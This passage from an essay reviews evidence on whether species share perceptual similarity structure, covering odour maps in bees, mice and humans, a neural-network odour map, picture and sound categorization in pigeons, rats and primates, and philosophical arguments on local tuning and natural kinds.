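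Guerrieri, Schubert and colleagues (2005), in *Perceptual and Neural Olfactory Similarity in Honeybees*, trained 2,048 bees in this way, each on one of sixteen odorants. The odorants had chains of six to nine carbon atoms and differed in their functional group, the small set of atoms that largely determines how a molecule reacts. They were aldehydes, ketones and two kinds of alcohol. The researchers tested each bee with four odours, and together the tests covered all 256 combinations of trained and tested odour.

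Bees generalized mostly to odorants with the same functional group or a similar chain length. After training on a nine-carbon odorant, they responded in 67% of tests with nine-carbon odorants, 53% with eight-carbon, 31% with seven-carbon and 23% with six-carbon ones. In a map built from the responses, three dimensions accounted for 75% of the variation. One represented chain length and the other two mostly separated the functional groups. The map did not separate the two kinds of alcohol, which differ only in where the functional group is attached.

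Bees trained on hexanal, an aldehyde, seldom responded to anything except other aldehydes, but bees trained on other odours often responded to hexanal. No map can show this asymmetry, because the distance between two points on a map is the same in both directions. Most pairs of odours showed little or no asymmetry, so the map is still a useful approximation.

Guerrieri and colleagues also compared the bees' behaviour with earlier recordings from the antennal lobe, the first part of the bee's brain to process smells. Odours that produced similar activity there tended to seem similar to the bees. The correlation was 0.54 across all 120 pairs of odours and 0.82 for the alcohols, for which more exact measurements were available. The recordings covered only about a quarter of the units in the antennal lobe, so fuller recordings might show a closer match.

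The researchers conclude that chain length and functional group are true dimensions of the bee's similarity space. Their results show that bees respond to both, but the odorants differed only in these two ways. If the researchers had used the scents of sixteen flowers, they might have found other dimensions, and chain length might have mattered much less.

### Where species agree

*Getting out the caliper* (Ackels and Schaefer, 2022) describes a way to measure odour similarity in mice that Nakayama, Gerkin and Rinberg developed in 2022. In this version of matching to sample, a mouse smells two odours, separated by a delay, and reports whether they match. The measured distances were larger between odours from different chemical groups, which fits the results from bees.

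Chain length also seems to matter to many animals. Guerrieri and colleagues review experiments with moths, cockroaches, rats, squirrel monkeys and people. The animals generally told two odorants apart more easily when the odorants differed more in their number of carbon atoms.

Insects and mammals might agree on which odours are similar only because all receptors have the same physical limits. Their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence for shared structure than the separate evolution of their receptors suggests. A receptor detects an odorant by binding to it, and a six-carbon alcohol fits into a receptor in much the same way as a seven-carbon one. An animal with almost any set of receptors would probably confuse these two more often than it confused either with a nine-carbon alcohol, even if the confusion was of no use to it.

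Mice and people also share some odour preferences. *Humans and Mice Express Similar Olfactory Preferences* (2009) found that mice kept their noses longest in holes containing the odours that people rate as most pleasant. *Mice and humans evaluate odor stimulus strength using common psychophysical principles* (2025) suggests that the two species also judge the strength of odours by similar rules. Mice that had learned to sort high from low concentrations of one odour could immediately do the same with two others. These similarities could reflect shared structure, but mice and humans are both mammals that eat a wide range of foods, so inheritance or similar tasks could also explain them.

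Chae, Kepple and colleagues (2019), in *Mosaic representations of odors in the input and output layers*, compared 1,666 chemical and physical properties of odorants with activity in the mouse's olfactory bulb, where the brain first processes smells. The properties described the activity poorly. Smell may depend partly on complicated combinations of properties that chemists have no reason to measure.

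### An odour map learned by a machine

A neural network can look for such combinations by itself. In 2023, Brian Lee and colleagues published a network that predicts how people will describe a molecule's smell from its structure. They called the result the principal odor map. Qian and colleagues, who used a network of the same kind, explain how it works:

1. The program represents a molecule as a graph, with a point for each atom and a line for each chemical bond. Every atom starts with a list of 45 numbers that describe it.
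2. The program updates each atom's numbers using those of the atoms it is bonded to, and then repeats this. In ethanol, which has two carbons and an oxygen in a row, the first update gives the end carbon information about the middle carbon. After the second, its numbers also reflect the oxygen.
3. The program adds up the results for all the atoms and passes them through several more layers, which reduce them to 256 numbers. These are the molecule's coordinates on the odour map.
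4. A final layer uses the coordinates to predict which of 138 labels, such as "garlic" or "floral", people would apply.

The program's predictions are useless at first. During training, it compares them with human labels for about 5,000 molecules and gradually adjusts its calculations to reduce the errors. Two molecules with different structures can end up close together if people describe them similarly, because the final layer has to produce similar labels for both.

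Lee and colleagues tested the network on 400 molecules it had not been trained on, and trained a panel of people to rate smells consistently. The network's description of a molecule was usually closer to the panel's average than the typical panellist's was. This was an advance, but individual ratings of smells vary a lot, so a single panellist is an easier standard to beat than the average of a second panel would be.

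Newer models have moved on to the harder problem of mixtures. Most natural smells are mixtures, and the original map handles only single molecules. Ravia, Snitz and colleagues had already collected 49,788 human judgements of how similar mixtures smell and used them to build a predictive model. In *High-Fidelity Tuning of Olfactory Mixture Distances in the Perceptual Space of Smell* (Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues, 2025), many research groups tried to predict how far apart two mixtures are in human perception. Predicting these distances is closer to measuring a similarity space than predicting labels is.

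Other models now describe smells in ordinary language instead of choosing from a fixed list. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (2026) introduced ODIEU, a test for judging these descriptions. The paper also compared several learned maps and found that coordinates from the DeepNose network could predict those of the principal odor map with a correlation of 0.85. Some agreement is expected, because both networks learned from human descriptions of smells.

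High accuracy scores for odour prediction can be misleading. *A systematic review of data and models for predicting food flavor* (2025) describes a network that predicted 104 labels from pictures of molecules with 98% accuracy. If a typical molecule has three of the 104 labels, a program that predicted no labels would be about 97% accurate. The network's F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly leaving a label out, was 0.88, which is still good but leaves more room for improvement than the accuracy suggests.

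### Smell and metabolism

Qian and colleagues then tested whether a map learned only from human descriptions could predict how other animals respond to odours. They collected 16 datasets from species including mosquitoes, fruit flies and mice. Some datasets contained the responses of single receptors, and others contained brain activity or behaviour. For each dataset, they trained one simple program to predict the responses from a molecule's coordinates on the map, and another to predict them from standard chemical measurements.

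The odour map matched or outperformed the chemical measurements on nearly all the smell data, even for insects, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. It had no consistent advantage in predicting properties unrelated to smell, such as drug side effects, and it did worse than the chemical measurements for receptors that detect chemicals inside the body, such as serotonin.

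Qian and colleagues suggest that the map works across species because it reflects metabolism, the chemical reactions that keep living things alive. Ripening fruit, rotting meat and a healthy mate all give off molecules that these reactions produce. If animals need to recognize the same processes, they might all benefit from treating the products of closely related reactions as similar.

To test this, the researchers used a database of known reactions in 17 species to count the fewest reactions needed to turn one odorant into another. They sampled 50 pairs of odorants for each number of reactions from 1 to 12. Distance on the odour map correlated at 0.93 with the number of reactions, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for two measures of structural difference. The map left about 14% of the variation unexplained, and the better structural measure left 36%. The map did particularly well when a single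 reaction changed a molecule's structure a lot but people described the two molecules similarly.

The researchers also checked whether a series of reactions follows a fairly straight path across the map. For a starting molecule A, a later molecule B and an end product D, they calculated:

*smoothness = d(A, D) / [d(A, B) + d(B, D)]*

Here *d* is the distance between two molecules. A straight path scores 1. If A is 3 units from B, B is 4 from D and A is 5 from D, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. The paths were smoother on the odour map than in spaces based on chemical structure.

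Molecules that occur together in nature were also closer on the odour map than expected. Qian and colleagues tested this with pairs found in the same essential oil, using 214 molecules from 303 oils. The effect was about twice as large as for structural similarity. In rose oil, for example, two molecules that come from the same starting chemical were close together on the map despite having very different structures.

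### Shared structure or a choice of odours

Qian and colleagues suspect that species' worlds of smell, their Umwelten, are more alike than biologists had thought. Their results support this less directly than they might seem to, because for most of the data the prediction program learned separately for each species how to use the map's 256 coordinates. A coordinate that strongly affects the predictions for a fly might barely affect those for a mouse. The map can therefore contain the information that both animals use even if they differ in which odours they perceive as most alike.

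A stricter test would use distances on the map without fitting them to each species. Qian and colleagues did this in mice, comparing the distances with differences in recorded activity in the olfactory cortex. For bees, researchers could compare the map with the generalization results of Guerrieri and colleagues.

The choice of odours could also make species look more alike than they are. The map was trained on molecules that people can smell and describe, so it is probably a poor guide to an odour that matters only to moths. Many animal experiments use similar molecules. For instance, the odorants in one of the mosquito experiments came from a fragrance catalogue. Species might agree about these molecules but not about the odours that researchers left out.

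Qian and colleagues partly address this. When they considered only the molecules that the network had been trained on, the map was still better for smell receptors than for receptors inside the body. Its advantage therefore depends on the task and not just on which molecules the researchers chose. But this control involved human receptors, so the choice of molecules may still have affected the comparison between species.

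*Shapley fields reveal mosaic chemotopic organization in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2026) suggests a simpler account of what humans and mice have in common. The researchers took features from a network trained on human smell and measured how much each contributed to predicting responses in the mouse's olfactory bulb. When they reduced these contributions to a few main patterns, eight of the ten largest each matched a single chemical class. Humans and mice may therefore share largely a sensitivity to chemical classes, which are real groupings but not specifically metabolic ones. The study used 59 odorants, mostly from 12 such classes, so the choice of odorants may have made classes stand out, as may also have happened with the bees.

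The link with metabolism could also arise inside the nose. Wachowiak, Acquah and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid nasal metabolism organizes the neural representation of odors*, found that enzymes in a mouse's nose quickly turn some odorants into others. If some of odorant A becomes odorant B, the two should activate some of the same receptors and may smell alike, even if grouping them doesn't help the mouse. This might explain some similarities between molecules one reaction apart, but it is less likely to explain why the correlation extends to molecules up to twelve reactions apart, many of them from plant pathways that a mouse's nose probably doesn't have.

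I think the evidence favours some shared structure in smell, mainly because a map based on human descriptions predicts responses in insects better than standard chemistry does. This result is much weaker evidence that bees, mice and people would sort the same odours into the same groups. To test that, researchers could give all three species the same odours in similar tasks, including odours that matter to only one of them. Qian and colleagues suggest studying animals that can live on foods few others can use. These animals may be especially sensitive to the smells of those foods and may separate odours that seem alike to people, as local tuning would predict.

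## Image and sound categories shared by birds, rodents, monkeys and humans

Researchers have tested several species with the same pictures and sounds, and some of the results suggest that these species perceive them in similar ways. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs into human categories, and pictures that are hard for marmosets to recognize are often hard for people too. This evidence is weaker than it looks because two animals can give the same answers for different reasons, and because people chose both the pictures and the categories in nearly all of these experiments.

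### Pigeons and photographs

In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons could learn to peck only when a photograph contained people, and that the birds could also do this with photographs they had never seen.

*Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976) extended this to trees, water and one particular woman, whom a photographer followed from time to time for about a year. Each of eleven pigeons worked on one category and saw 80 slides a day, about half of which contained an example. Pecking sometimes earned food when the slide contained an example, but never otherwise.

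The researchers tried not to give the birds an easy cue. They photographed trees in all four seasons, near and far, and often partly hidden. Many of the pictures without water showed something blue, shiny or smooth, and the pictures without trees included celery and a vine on a wall.

After about 75 sessions, the birds had ten sessions with only new pictures. The researchers estimated how likely a pigeon was to peck faster at a random picture containing the target (trees, water or the woman) than at a random picture without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The averages were 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman, about the same as in sessions that included familiar pictures.

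Herrnstein and Loveland suggested that pigeons learned to pick out people so easily because they already had a concept of people. If so, this would be good evidence for shared structure, because birds and mammals last had a common ancestor about 310 million years ago and their visual systems have developed independently since. But Dittrich and Adam (2010) cite these facts as a reason to doubt that birds see photographs as we do. The rewards could instead have taught the pigeons a grouping they didn't have before.

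### Pigeons and medical images

Pigeons can learn at least one category they can't have evolved to recognize. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues trained them to sort microscope images of breast tissue into benign and malignant by pecking a blue or yellow button. Accuracy rose from 50% to 85% in 15 days. The researchers then mixed in new images and gave food for either answer, so the birds couldn't learn from the test. On the first day of testing, the birds were right on 85% of the new images and 87% of the familiar ones.

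The malignant samples tended to be darker and have more contrast. The researchers therefore gave four other pigeons images in a single hue, with brightness and contrast adjusted to reduce these differences. These birds also learned the training images well, but did worse on new ones than the birds that had seen full colour. Hue and brightness probably helped the first group, but the second group's success shows that pigeons can also use texture or structure.

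The birds did less well with X-rays. They learned to detect tiny calcium deposits that can indicate cancer, and later averaged 72% on new images and 84% on familiar ones. When they had to judge whether a lump was malignant, which is also hard for radiologists, two birds reached about 80% on the training images after 80 days and two reached about 60%. All four were at chance on new images. They had memorized the training images without learning the category, which only the tests with new images could show.

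Levenson and colleagues also combined the votes of the four pigeons trained on single-hue tissue images. The group scored 0.99 on the same kind of measure that Herrnstein used, while individual birds scored 0.73–0.85. The birds had already trained on all of these images, so this didn't test generalization. The group's higher score suggests that the birds often made mistakes on different images, since combining votes can't correct a mistake that every bird makes. They may have relied on different features or just had lapses of attention.

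### The same answers from different features

A single feature could be enough to sort photographs of trees well. If 90% of the photographs with trees contained fine green texture, but only 10% of the others did, a bird that pecked whenever it saw this texture would be right 90% of the time, even with new photographs. But it would treat a lawn as a tree and miss a bare tree in winter.

Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) concluded that pigeons probably reduce complicated picture categories to a few visual features or dimensions. If so, a pigeon's category might match a human one in the photographs an experimenter happened to take, but not in others.

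One way to find out is to remove a possible cue, as was done with the colour of the tissue samples. *Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images* (2011) describes a test in which a macaque and people had to pick out pictures of animals. The researchers had equalized the amounts of coarse and fine detail in the pictures, so these couldn't be used as a cue. The monkey still did better than chance with most families of animals, including hedgehogs (71%) and aardvarks (67%), which it had probably never seen. It scored only 44% with armadillos, perhaps because of their unusual texture.

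### Object recognition in rats

Changing an object's appearance is another way to separate strategies. A rat that has memorized a patch of light in one corner of a picture should fail when the object turns or shrinks. In *A rodent model for the study of invariant visual object recognition*, Zoccolan, Oertelt and colleagues (2009) trained rats to tell two computer-generated objects apart. Without further training, the rats then recognized the objects at new sizes, at new angles and in new lighting. They must have perceived the new views as similar to the old ones in some way.

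In *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques*, Kell, Bokor and colleagues (2022) gave the same task to marmosets, monkeys about as big as rats. The marmosets were right 93% of the time on average, and the rats 71%. New sizes and angles hardly affected the marmosets, but the rats did much worse with them. Rats have far blurrier vision, so they were shown larger images. Even on the view they had trained on, the rats were right only 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the marmosets, so inattention may explain part of the gap.

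A simple computer program that used only the brightness of individual pixels scored 97.5% on the task, so an animal could do well without a sophisticated sense of shape.

In *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats*, Zoccolan (2015) argues that rats can combine several features of an object's shape. *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition* (2015) describes evidence that rats see some new views of an object as similar from the start but have to learn others one by one.

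Rats seem to miss some similarities that are obvious to people. *The importance of contrast features in rat vision* (2023) describes an experiment in which rats couldn't learn to tell squares from rectangles by their ratio of height to width. *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats* (2021) concludes that rats' representations of objects are less abstract than those of primates. Rats and people may therefore agree that two views show the same object but disagree about which objects have the same shape.

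### Which pictures are hard for primates

If two species recognize objects in similar ways, they should tend to make mistakes on the same pictures. Kell and colleagues tested this with 400 pictures of four objects, including a camel and a wrench. The objects varied in size, position and angle, and appeared against unrelated backgrounds. This time the pixel program was close to chance. Five marmosets averaged 80% correct and seven people 94%, although the marmosets saw each picture for 250 milliseconds and the people for 50.

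The researchers calculated how easy each picture was compared with others of the same object:

*relative ease = d′ᵢ − d̄′*

*d′ᵢ* measures how well the animals recognized picture *i*, allowing for any preference for one answer, and *d̄′* is the average for all pictures of that object. If camels average 2.0 and one camel picture scores 1.2, that picture's relative ease is −0.8. Subtracting the average keeps a general difficulty with camels from affecting the comparison. The table shows how closely relative ease matched across the 400 pictures, after the researchers allowed for measurement noise.

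| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One person and another | 0.88 |
| Marmosets and macaques | 0.80 |
| Macaques and people | 0.77 |
| Marmosets and people | 0.73 |
| AlexNet (an image-recognition network) and people | 0.52 |

The marmosets' results account for about 53% of the variation in people's results, while another person's results account for about 77% (both figures are squared correlations). Artificial networks that were as accurate as the marmosets matched people less well, so the similarity between marmosets and people isn't only due to some pictures being hard for any good recognizer.

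Marmosets, macaques and people have similarly organized visual areas in their brains, so they could have inherited a way of recognizing objects from a common ancestor. That might explain why marmosets make such similar mistakes to people, even though they live in trees and have brains that weigh about 8 grams, compared with about 1,500 grams for a human brain.

The match is much weaker for faces. In *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2025) had people and marmosets distinguish human faces from macaque faces in pictures without colour or texture. People scored 91% and marmosets 78%, and both did worse when the faces were upside down or had light and dark reversed. But the two species' results on individual pictures correlated at only 0.23, and at 0.38 for upright faces with ordinary lighting.

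One of the two faces was human and neither was a marmoset's, so people and marmosets may have used different cues. The face task also differed from the object task in other ways, such as the lack of texture, so the results don't show that primates generally agree more about objects than about faces.

### Similarity in monkey and human brains

The animals in these experiments had all learned a task from rewards. But *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) compared two monkeys and four people without training them to sort anything. All six saw the same 92 pictures of objects while keeping their eyes on a fixed point.

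The researchers compared activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain that helps primates recognize objects. They recorded from 674 nerve cells in the monkeys and used a brain scanner with the people. For each pair of pictures, they calculated:

*dissimilarity = 1 − r*

Here *r* is the correlation between the patterns of activity that the two pictures produced. If both pictures strongly excite the same cells and leave the others quiet, *r* is near 1 and the dissimilarity is near 0. Each species gets a table of 4,186 dissimilarities, one for each pair of pictures. Comparing the tables avoids having to decide which part of a monkey's brain corresponds to which part of a person's.

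In both species, the main division was between animate and inanimate things. Within the animate group, faces and bodies formed their own groups, and animal faces were close to human faces even when the two looked very different. The animate-inanimate division was weak in the parts of the human brain that process images first, so it doesn't seem to come from simple visual features alone.

The correlation between the monkey and human tables was 0.49, so one accounts for about 24% of the variation in the other. Noise in the measurements probably lowered the correlation. It was similar among animate things alone (0.51) but weaker among inanimate things (0.20). There was no significant correlation among human faces (−0.05), though only 12 pictures showed them.

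Human faces also produced more varied activity in human brains than in monkey brains. This would fit local tuning's prediction that each species is better at telling its own members apart. The monkeys' brains seemed to separate monkey and ape faces better than human brains did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The division between animate and inanimate may depend partly on the pictures used. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* (2013) reports that another set of objects did not divide neatly this way in the same part of the monkey brain. Faces and four-legged animals still formed fairly compact groups, but most groups contained both animate and inanimate things. The earlier set included 24 faces, which may have made the division look sharper.

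Two things can also evoke similar brain activity without seeming as similar to the animal. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (2013) compared people's brain activity with people's judgements of how alike the pictures were, and found a correlation of only 0.39. The match between monkey and human brains is therefore only indirect evidence of what each species perceives as similar.

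Evidence from dogs suggests that the division between animate and inanimate things isn't limited to primates. *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog* (2023) found that animate pictures produced more consistent patterns of brain activity than inanimate ones in both dogs and people. Dogs are more distantly related to people than monkeys are, but they are still mammals.

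### Pulsed sounds in mice and people

The closest match between species comes from sounds. Seiler, Cazzetta and colleagues (2026), in *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures*, tested 152 people and 11 mice with one-second sounds made of short pulses of noise. The sounds varied in the number of pulses per second, how irregularly groups of pulses were spaced, and whether more pulses came in the first half or the second.

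People first rated how similar the sounds were in every pair. The number of pulses affected their ratings more than five times as much as either irregularity or the balance between halves. They then learned to sort the sounds by each feature in turn and were paid for correct answers. In the second half of each task, they averaged 86% correct for the number of pulses, 63% for irregularity and 54% for the balance between halves.

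The mice sorted the sounds only by the number of pulses. If a sound had 8–11 pulses, a mouse could get water by keeping its nose in a port. If the sound had 3–6, this earned the mouse a puff of air instead. For both species, the researchers calculated similarity from the choices made in the task:

*similarity = 1 − |p₁ − p₂|*

For the mice, *p₁* and *p₂* are how often they responded to each sound. If they responded to one sound 90% of the time and to the other 20% of the time, the similarity was 0.3.

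The similarities measured in mice correlated at 0.88 with those measured in people doing the same task. Training explains much of this close match, because any animal that learned the task would respond often to sounds with many pulses and rarely to sounds with few. Two sounds that both signaled water would also count as similar by this measure, even if the mice could easily tell them apart.

The comparison with people's ratings is more informative because people gave their ratings before any training. The table shows how strongly these ratings correlated with the similarities from each task.

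| Task | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| People sorting by number of pulses | 0.90 |
| Mice sorting by number of pulses | 0.77 |
| People sorting by irregularity | 0.52 |
| People sorting by balance between halves | 0.22 |

The mice's results matched people's ratings better than did the results of people who sorted by either of the other two features, so the choice of task seems to matter at least as much as the species. If the mice had learned to sort by the balance between halves, their results might have matched people's ratings poorly.

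Other differences could have weakened the match. The mice either responded or didn't, while people chose between two keys. The mice needed 1,000–2,000 trials to learn the easiest version, and the researchers used only the mice's later choices but all 170 of each person's trials. People's ratings divided the sounds between four and five pulses, but the mice's rewards put the boundary at seven.

Seiler and colleagues suggest that mice and people form similar maps because their brains are alike and the sounds around them have similar timing. The results are compatible with this explanation, but don't show that an untrained mouse would find the number of pulses as important as people do. The mice did respond differently to some sounds with the same number of pulses. If people also treated those sounds differently, that would be better evidence, because the rewards couldn't explain the similarity.

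### Who chose the categories

An animal that learns a human category in training wouldn't necessarily have formed it without training. Experimenters tend to choose categories that are obvious to people, so a category obvious only to pigeons would probably never be tested. They also choose the examples, and photographs usually show an object large and clear enough for a person to recognize, although Herrnstein and colleagues deliberately included pictures in which the object was easy to overlook.

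Experiments can test whether animals learn arbitrary categories as well as others. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* (2026) describes experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which monkeys learned random groupings of pictures slowly and applied them poorly to new ones. The monkeys did better at separating indoor from outdoor scenes, and objects that are large in real life from small ones. They could not extend a distinction between objects from Eastern and Western cultures to new pictures, which people do well.

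The categories the monkeys learned well must each have some visual pattern that monkeys can use. This supports the idea that monkeys and people share some category structure, but it doesn't show that the monkeys would have sorted the pictures that way without training. Experience matters too. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* (2015) found that people and macaques differed in how an object's background affected their ability to categorize it. The macaques had always lived in captivity, so they may not have learned which objects usually appear in which places.

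The best evidence for a category that species share without training comes from the brain activity of mammals, which distinguishes animate from inanimate things. Rats also see different views of an object as similar without training on each view, but that is a much simpler grouping than "tree" or "animal". Pigeons, which are much more distantly related to people, learned to sort photographs and tissue samples only after people rewarded them for using human categories.

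## Does selection fit similarity to local tasks or to kinds all species share?

Species clearly differ in what they perceive as similar, but biologists have linked only a few of these differences to selection for a particular task. Even those few don't show that each species groups things in a way that suits it alone.

The table compares the main cases. Its last column shows how strong the evidence is that selection for the proposed task caused the difference. This is harder to show than that the animal benefits from the difference today.

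| Case | What differs | What the animals share | Proposed task | Evidence that selection for the task caused the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees and humans | Bees see ultraviolet well and red badly | Three receptor types, compared with one another | Telling flowers apart | Weak: the bee's receptors are much older than flowers |
| Birds with the violet or the ultraviolet pigment | Discrimination at short wavelengths | Four cone types from early vertebrates | Seeing plumage | Weak: plumage doesn't reliably predict the pigment |
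| Dichromat and trichromat capuchins | The red-green dimension | The blue-yellow dimension, brightness and most of the diet | Finding fruit and insects | Moderate for why both types persist, weak for how trichromacy began |
| Red and blue cichlids | Sensitivity to long wavelengths | Recent ancestry and the same lake | Seeing in the light at each depth | Fairly strong for the pigments, weak for females' preferences |
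| Mantis shrimps and other animals | Twelve receptor types but coarse discrimination | Probably some comparison between receptors | Recognizing colours quickly | Weak: researchers still disagree about how the system works |
| Zebra and Bengalese finches | A boundary between orange and red | Probably almost the same receptors | Judging beaks | Suggestive: only two species, which also differ in other ways |
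| Echolocation and vision | Echoes depend on texture and material but not colour | Recognition of some shapes | Finding food in the dark | Weak: physics explains much of the difference |
| Electric sense and vision | Electric colour, which eyes can't detect | Groups such as larvae and plants | Finding larvae | Weak: fish feed by electric colour, but that doesn't show why the sense evolved |
| Smell in insects and mammals | Separately evolved receptors | Sensitivity to chain length and chemical group | Recognizing food and mates | Weak: few tests used odours that matter to only one species |
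| Pictures shown to monkeys and humans | Similarities among individual faces | Groups of animate and inanimate things | Recognizing one's own species | Weak: the result for monkey faces wasn't statistically significant |

The cichlids' pigments are probably the best case for selection, because every other case still has at least one strong rival explanation, such as inheritance or a physical limit.

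### The argument for local tuning

The argument from these cases to local tuning goes roughly like this:

1. Species have different similarity spaces.
2. The differences match differences in the species' tasks.
3. Natural selection produced the match.
4. Therefore, selection fits similarity to each species' own tasks and not to kinds that all species share.

Species clearly differ in what they perceive as similar, since some petals that look identical to a human look different to a bee. There is less evidence of a difference for stimuli that both species can tell apart, because researchers have rarely given two species the same stimuli in the same task.

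Perceived similarity does not consistently match local tasks. Male capuchins eat the same fruit as their sisters, but all the males are dichromats, while some females are trichromats. Howler monkeys eat many leaves and long-tailed macaques eat mostly fruit, yet their visual pigments are nearly the same. Physical limits also explain some differences. For example, bats cannot detect colour by echolocation.

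Biologists may also choose the task after seeing the difference. Most animals feed, avoid predators and find mates, so a biologist can usually think of some task that would explain a given boundary. Predictions made in advance are more convincing, so the comparison with Bengalese finches was worth doing even though it involved only one other species.

To show that selection produced a match, biologists have to rule out inheritance. A dozen bee species with the same receptors may be one piece of evidence rather than twelve, because all of them could have inherited the receptors from one ancestor. It would be better to find pairs of close relatives in which only one species has the task and only one has the trait. If the task has nothing to do with the trait, the chance that the trait turns up in the predicted species in all *n* pairs is:

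*(1/2)ⁿ*

This is 50% for one pair and about 3% for five. The finches are one pair. The cichlids at several islands count as more than one pair only to the extent that selection acted separately at each island.

Genetics and the demands of extra receptors can also produce a difference that looks like tuning to a local task. Dichromat capuchins seem to confuse colours that they would benefit from telling apart, and their genes explain this better than their task does. In other species, an extra receptor type might not be worth the energy or space it uses.

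Selection matched the signals of flowers to the senses of bees and bats, but probably by changing the flowers rather than the senses.

Selection may have favoured colour vision because it helps with many tasks, rather than any single one. Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, compare colour vision with flight. Moving through the air has no use in itself, but it helps an animal find food and mates and escape predators. Detecting how surfaces reflect light could be useful in the same way. This fits the evidence that bees have general-purpose colour vision.

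### Different senses in one world

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a similarity space can have dimensions that suit one species and still track regularities that matter to others. A bird could find insect larvae by their colour, a bat by their echo and an elephantnose fish by how much electric charge they store. Selection would then have tuned each sense to its own task, and all three animals would still group larvae with larvae.

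Allen (2009), in *Inter-species variation in colour perception*, develops a similar idea about colour. Experiments suggest that pigeons see light on either side of 540 nanometres as two different hues, while people see a greenish yellow there with no boundary. If a pigeon and a person attribute incompatible colours to the same object, at least one of them must be wrong, and it seems arbitrary to say it is the pigeon. Allen argues that the colours are compatible. An object can't be both square and circular, but it can be both square and heavy, because shape and weight are different kinds of property. Human and pigeon colours may also be different kinds of property.

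This view, called selectionism, holds that objects already have many colours and that a perceiver's visual system determines which of them the perceiver sees. The name has nothing to do with natural selection. Allen quotes the philosopher David Wiggins's comparison, made about concepts, that the mesh of a net determines which fish we catch but not which fish are in the sea.

Allen's case for a difference in kind relies on the hue circle. Human hues shade into one another all the way round, so the circle has no gap where a pigeon's extra hues could go. Widening it to make room would change the similarities among the existing hues, and Allen assumes that those similarities are part of what makes each hue the colour it is.

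If pigeon colours don't resemble human colours at all, it is unclear why we should call them colours. Allen suggests that both depend on how objects affect light, and that both may be organized into opposing pairs. That seems reasonable, but the argument needs stronger evidence about pigeons. Their switch in responses near 540 nanometres may be because the test colours were unevenly spaced for their eyes, and nobody knows how many dimensions their colour experience has.

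Selectionism would show that different species can all perceive real properties, but not that their groupings are natural kinds, which have to support further predictions. However, natural kinds may be more varied than the argument for local tuning assumes. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, points out that scientists can describe a pig as made of molecules, cells or metabolic systems, and that none of these descriptions is more natural than the others. Magnus counts a category as a natural kind for a domain if science of that domain can't succeed without it.

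Khalidi's *Naturalizing Kinds* describes a nineteenth-century example from John Stuart Mill, in which a zoologist sorts fossils into families and a geologist sorts them by period. Neither is mistaken, and two species could likewise group the same things differently, each in the way that supports the predictions it needs.

A grouping can still be a bad one. Mill complained that Linnaeus had classified plants by the numbers of stamens and pistils in their flowers, although plants with the same numbers had little else in common. An animal's groups can also have members that share little beyond the feature used to group them. A bee's colour groups are good when they help it predict which flowers hold nectar, even though they would be useless to a geologist, a bat or a tick.

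### Senses that serve the animal

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask what a sense indicates about the world. Akins (1996), in *Of sensory systems and the “aboutness” of mental states*, argues that at least some senses are "narcissistic", meaning that their signals depend on the animal's own interests. Akins's main example is the sense of temperature in human skin.

Parchment (2016) summarizes the argument in *Closing the Representational Gap*. If the skin worked like a set of thermometers, it would give the same signal whenever the temperature was the same. Its signals would also preserve the order and spacing of temperatures, without exaggerating those that matter more to the body.

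The skin meets none of the three conditions. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to lukewarm water, the water feels warmer to the hand that was in the cold. A cold receptor can fire at similar rates at the low and high ends of its temperature range. The head also feels cold more acutely than the feet do, which makes sense if the brain needs more protection. The signal from the head is closer to a warning that the head is too cold than to a measurement of temperature.

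A sense usually has to track something in the world to be useful to the animal. If senses didn't do this, there would be little reason to expect different species to group things alike. Feeling too cold, for example, is useful only if it tends to happen when the body really is at risk from cold. The signal depends on temperature, as well as on the body part and the recent past. A cold receptor can respond equally to two temperatures, just as a cone can respond equally to two wavelengths, but the nervous system can often resolve the ambiguity by comparing receptor types.

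Temperature may also be a special case, because receptors in the skin help to monitor the body itself. But an animal that hunts or flies has to find things some distance away. An elephantnose fish, for example, can judge an object's distance, which no single receptor in its skin could measure.

Akins also thinks that a sense can guide movement without representing a world of stable objects. This is a good reason not to infer too much from an animal's choices. A tick, for example, doesn't need to represent a mammal to drop onto one. But dolphins and elephantnose fish can recognize with one sense an object they learned through another, which suggests that at least some animals represent objects as more than triggers for a particular movement.

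### Whether perceivers create what they perceive

In *Ways of coloring*, Thompson, Palacios and Varela (1992) use comparisons between species to argue that colour is neither simply in the object nor simply in the head. In their view, vision guides the animal's activity rather than recovering features of the environment that exist independently of the animal. This activity largely determines what the environment is.

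Flowers seem to fit this view well, since bees' visits helped to shape the colours that bees now see. Byrne and Hilbert report that Thompson used such coevolution as his main illustration of the view in a later book. They reply that a car company might design its cupholders to fit a coffee company's cups, the coffee company might then adjust its cups to fit better, and so on. The cups and cupholders would have shaped each other, but this wouldn't show that the shape of a cup depends on there being a cupholder.

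This seems like a strong objection. Bees help explain why petals reflect ultraviolet, but petals would still reflect it if every bee died. The flower case also doesn't generalize easily, because rocks and lake water did not evolve to suit any animal.

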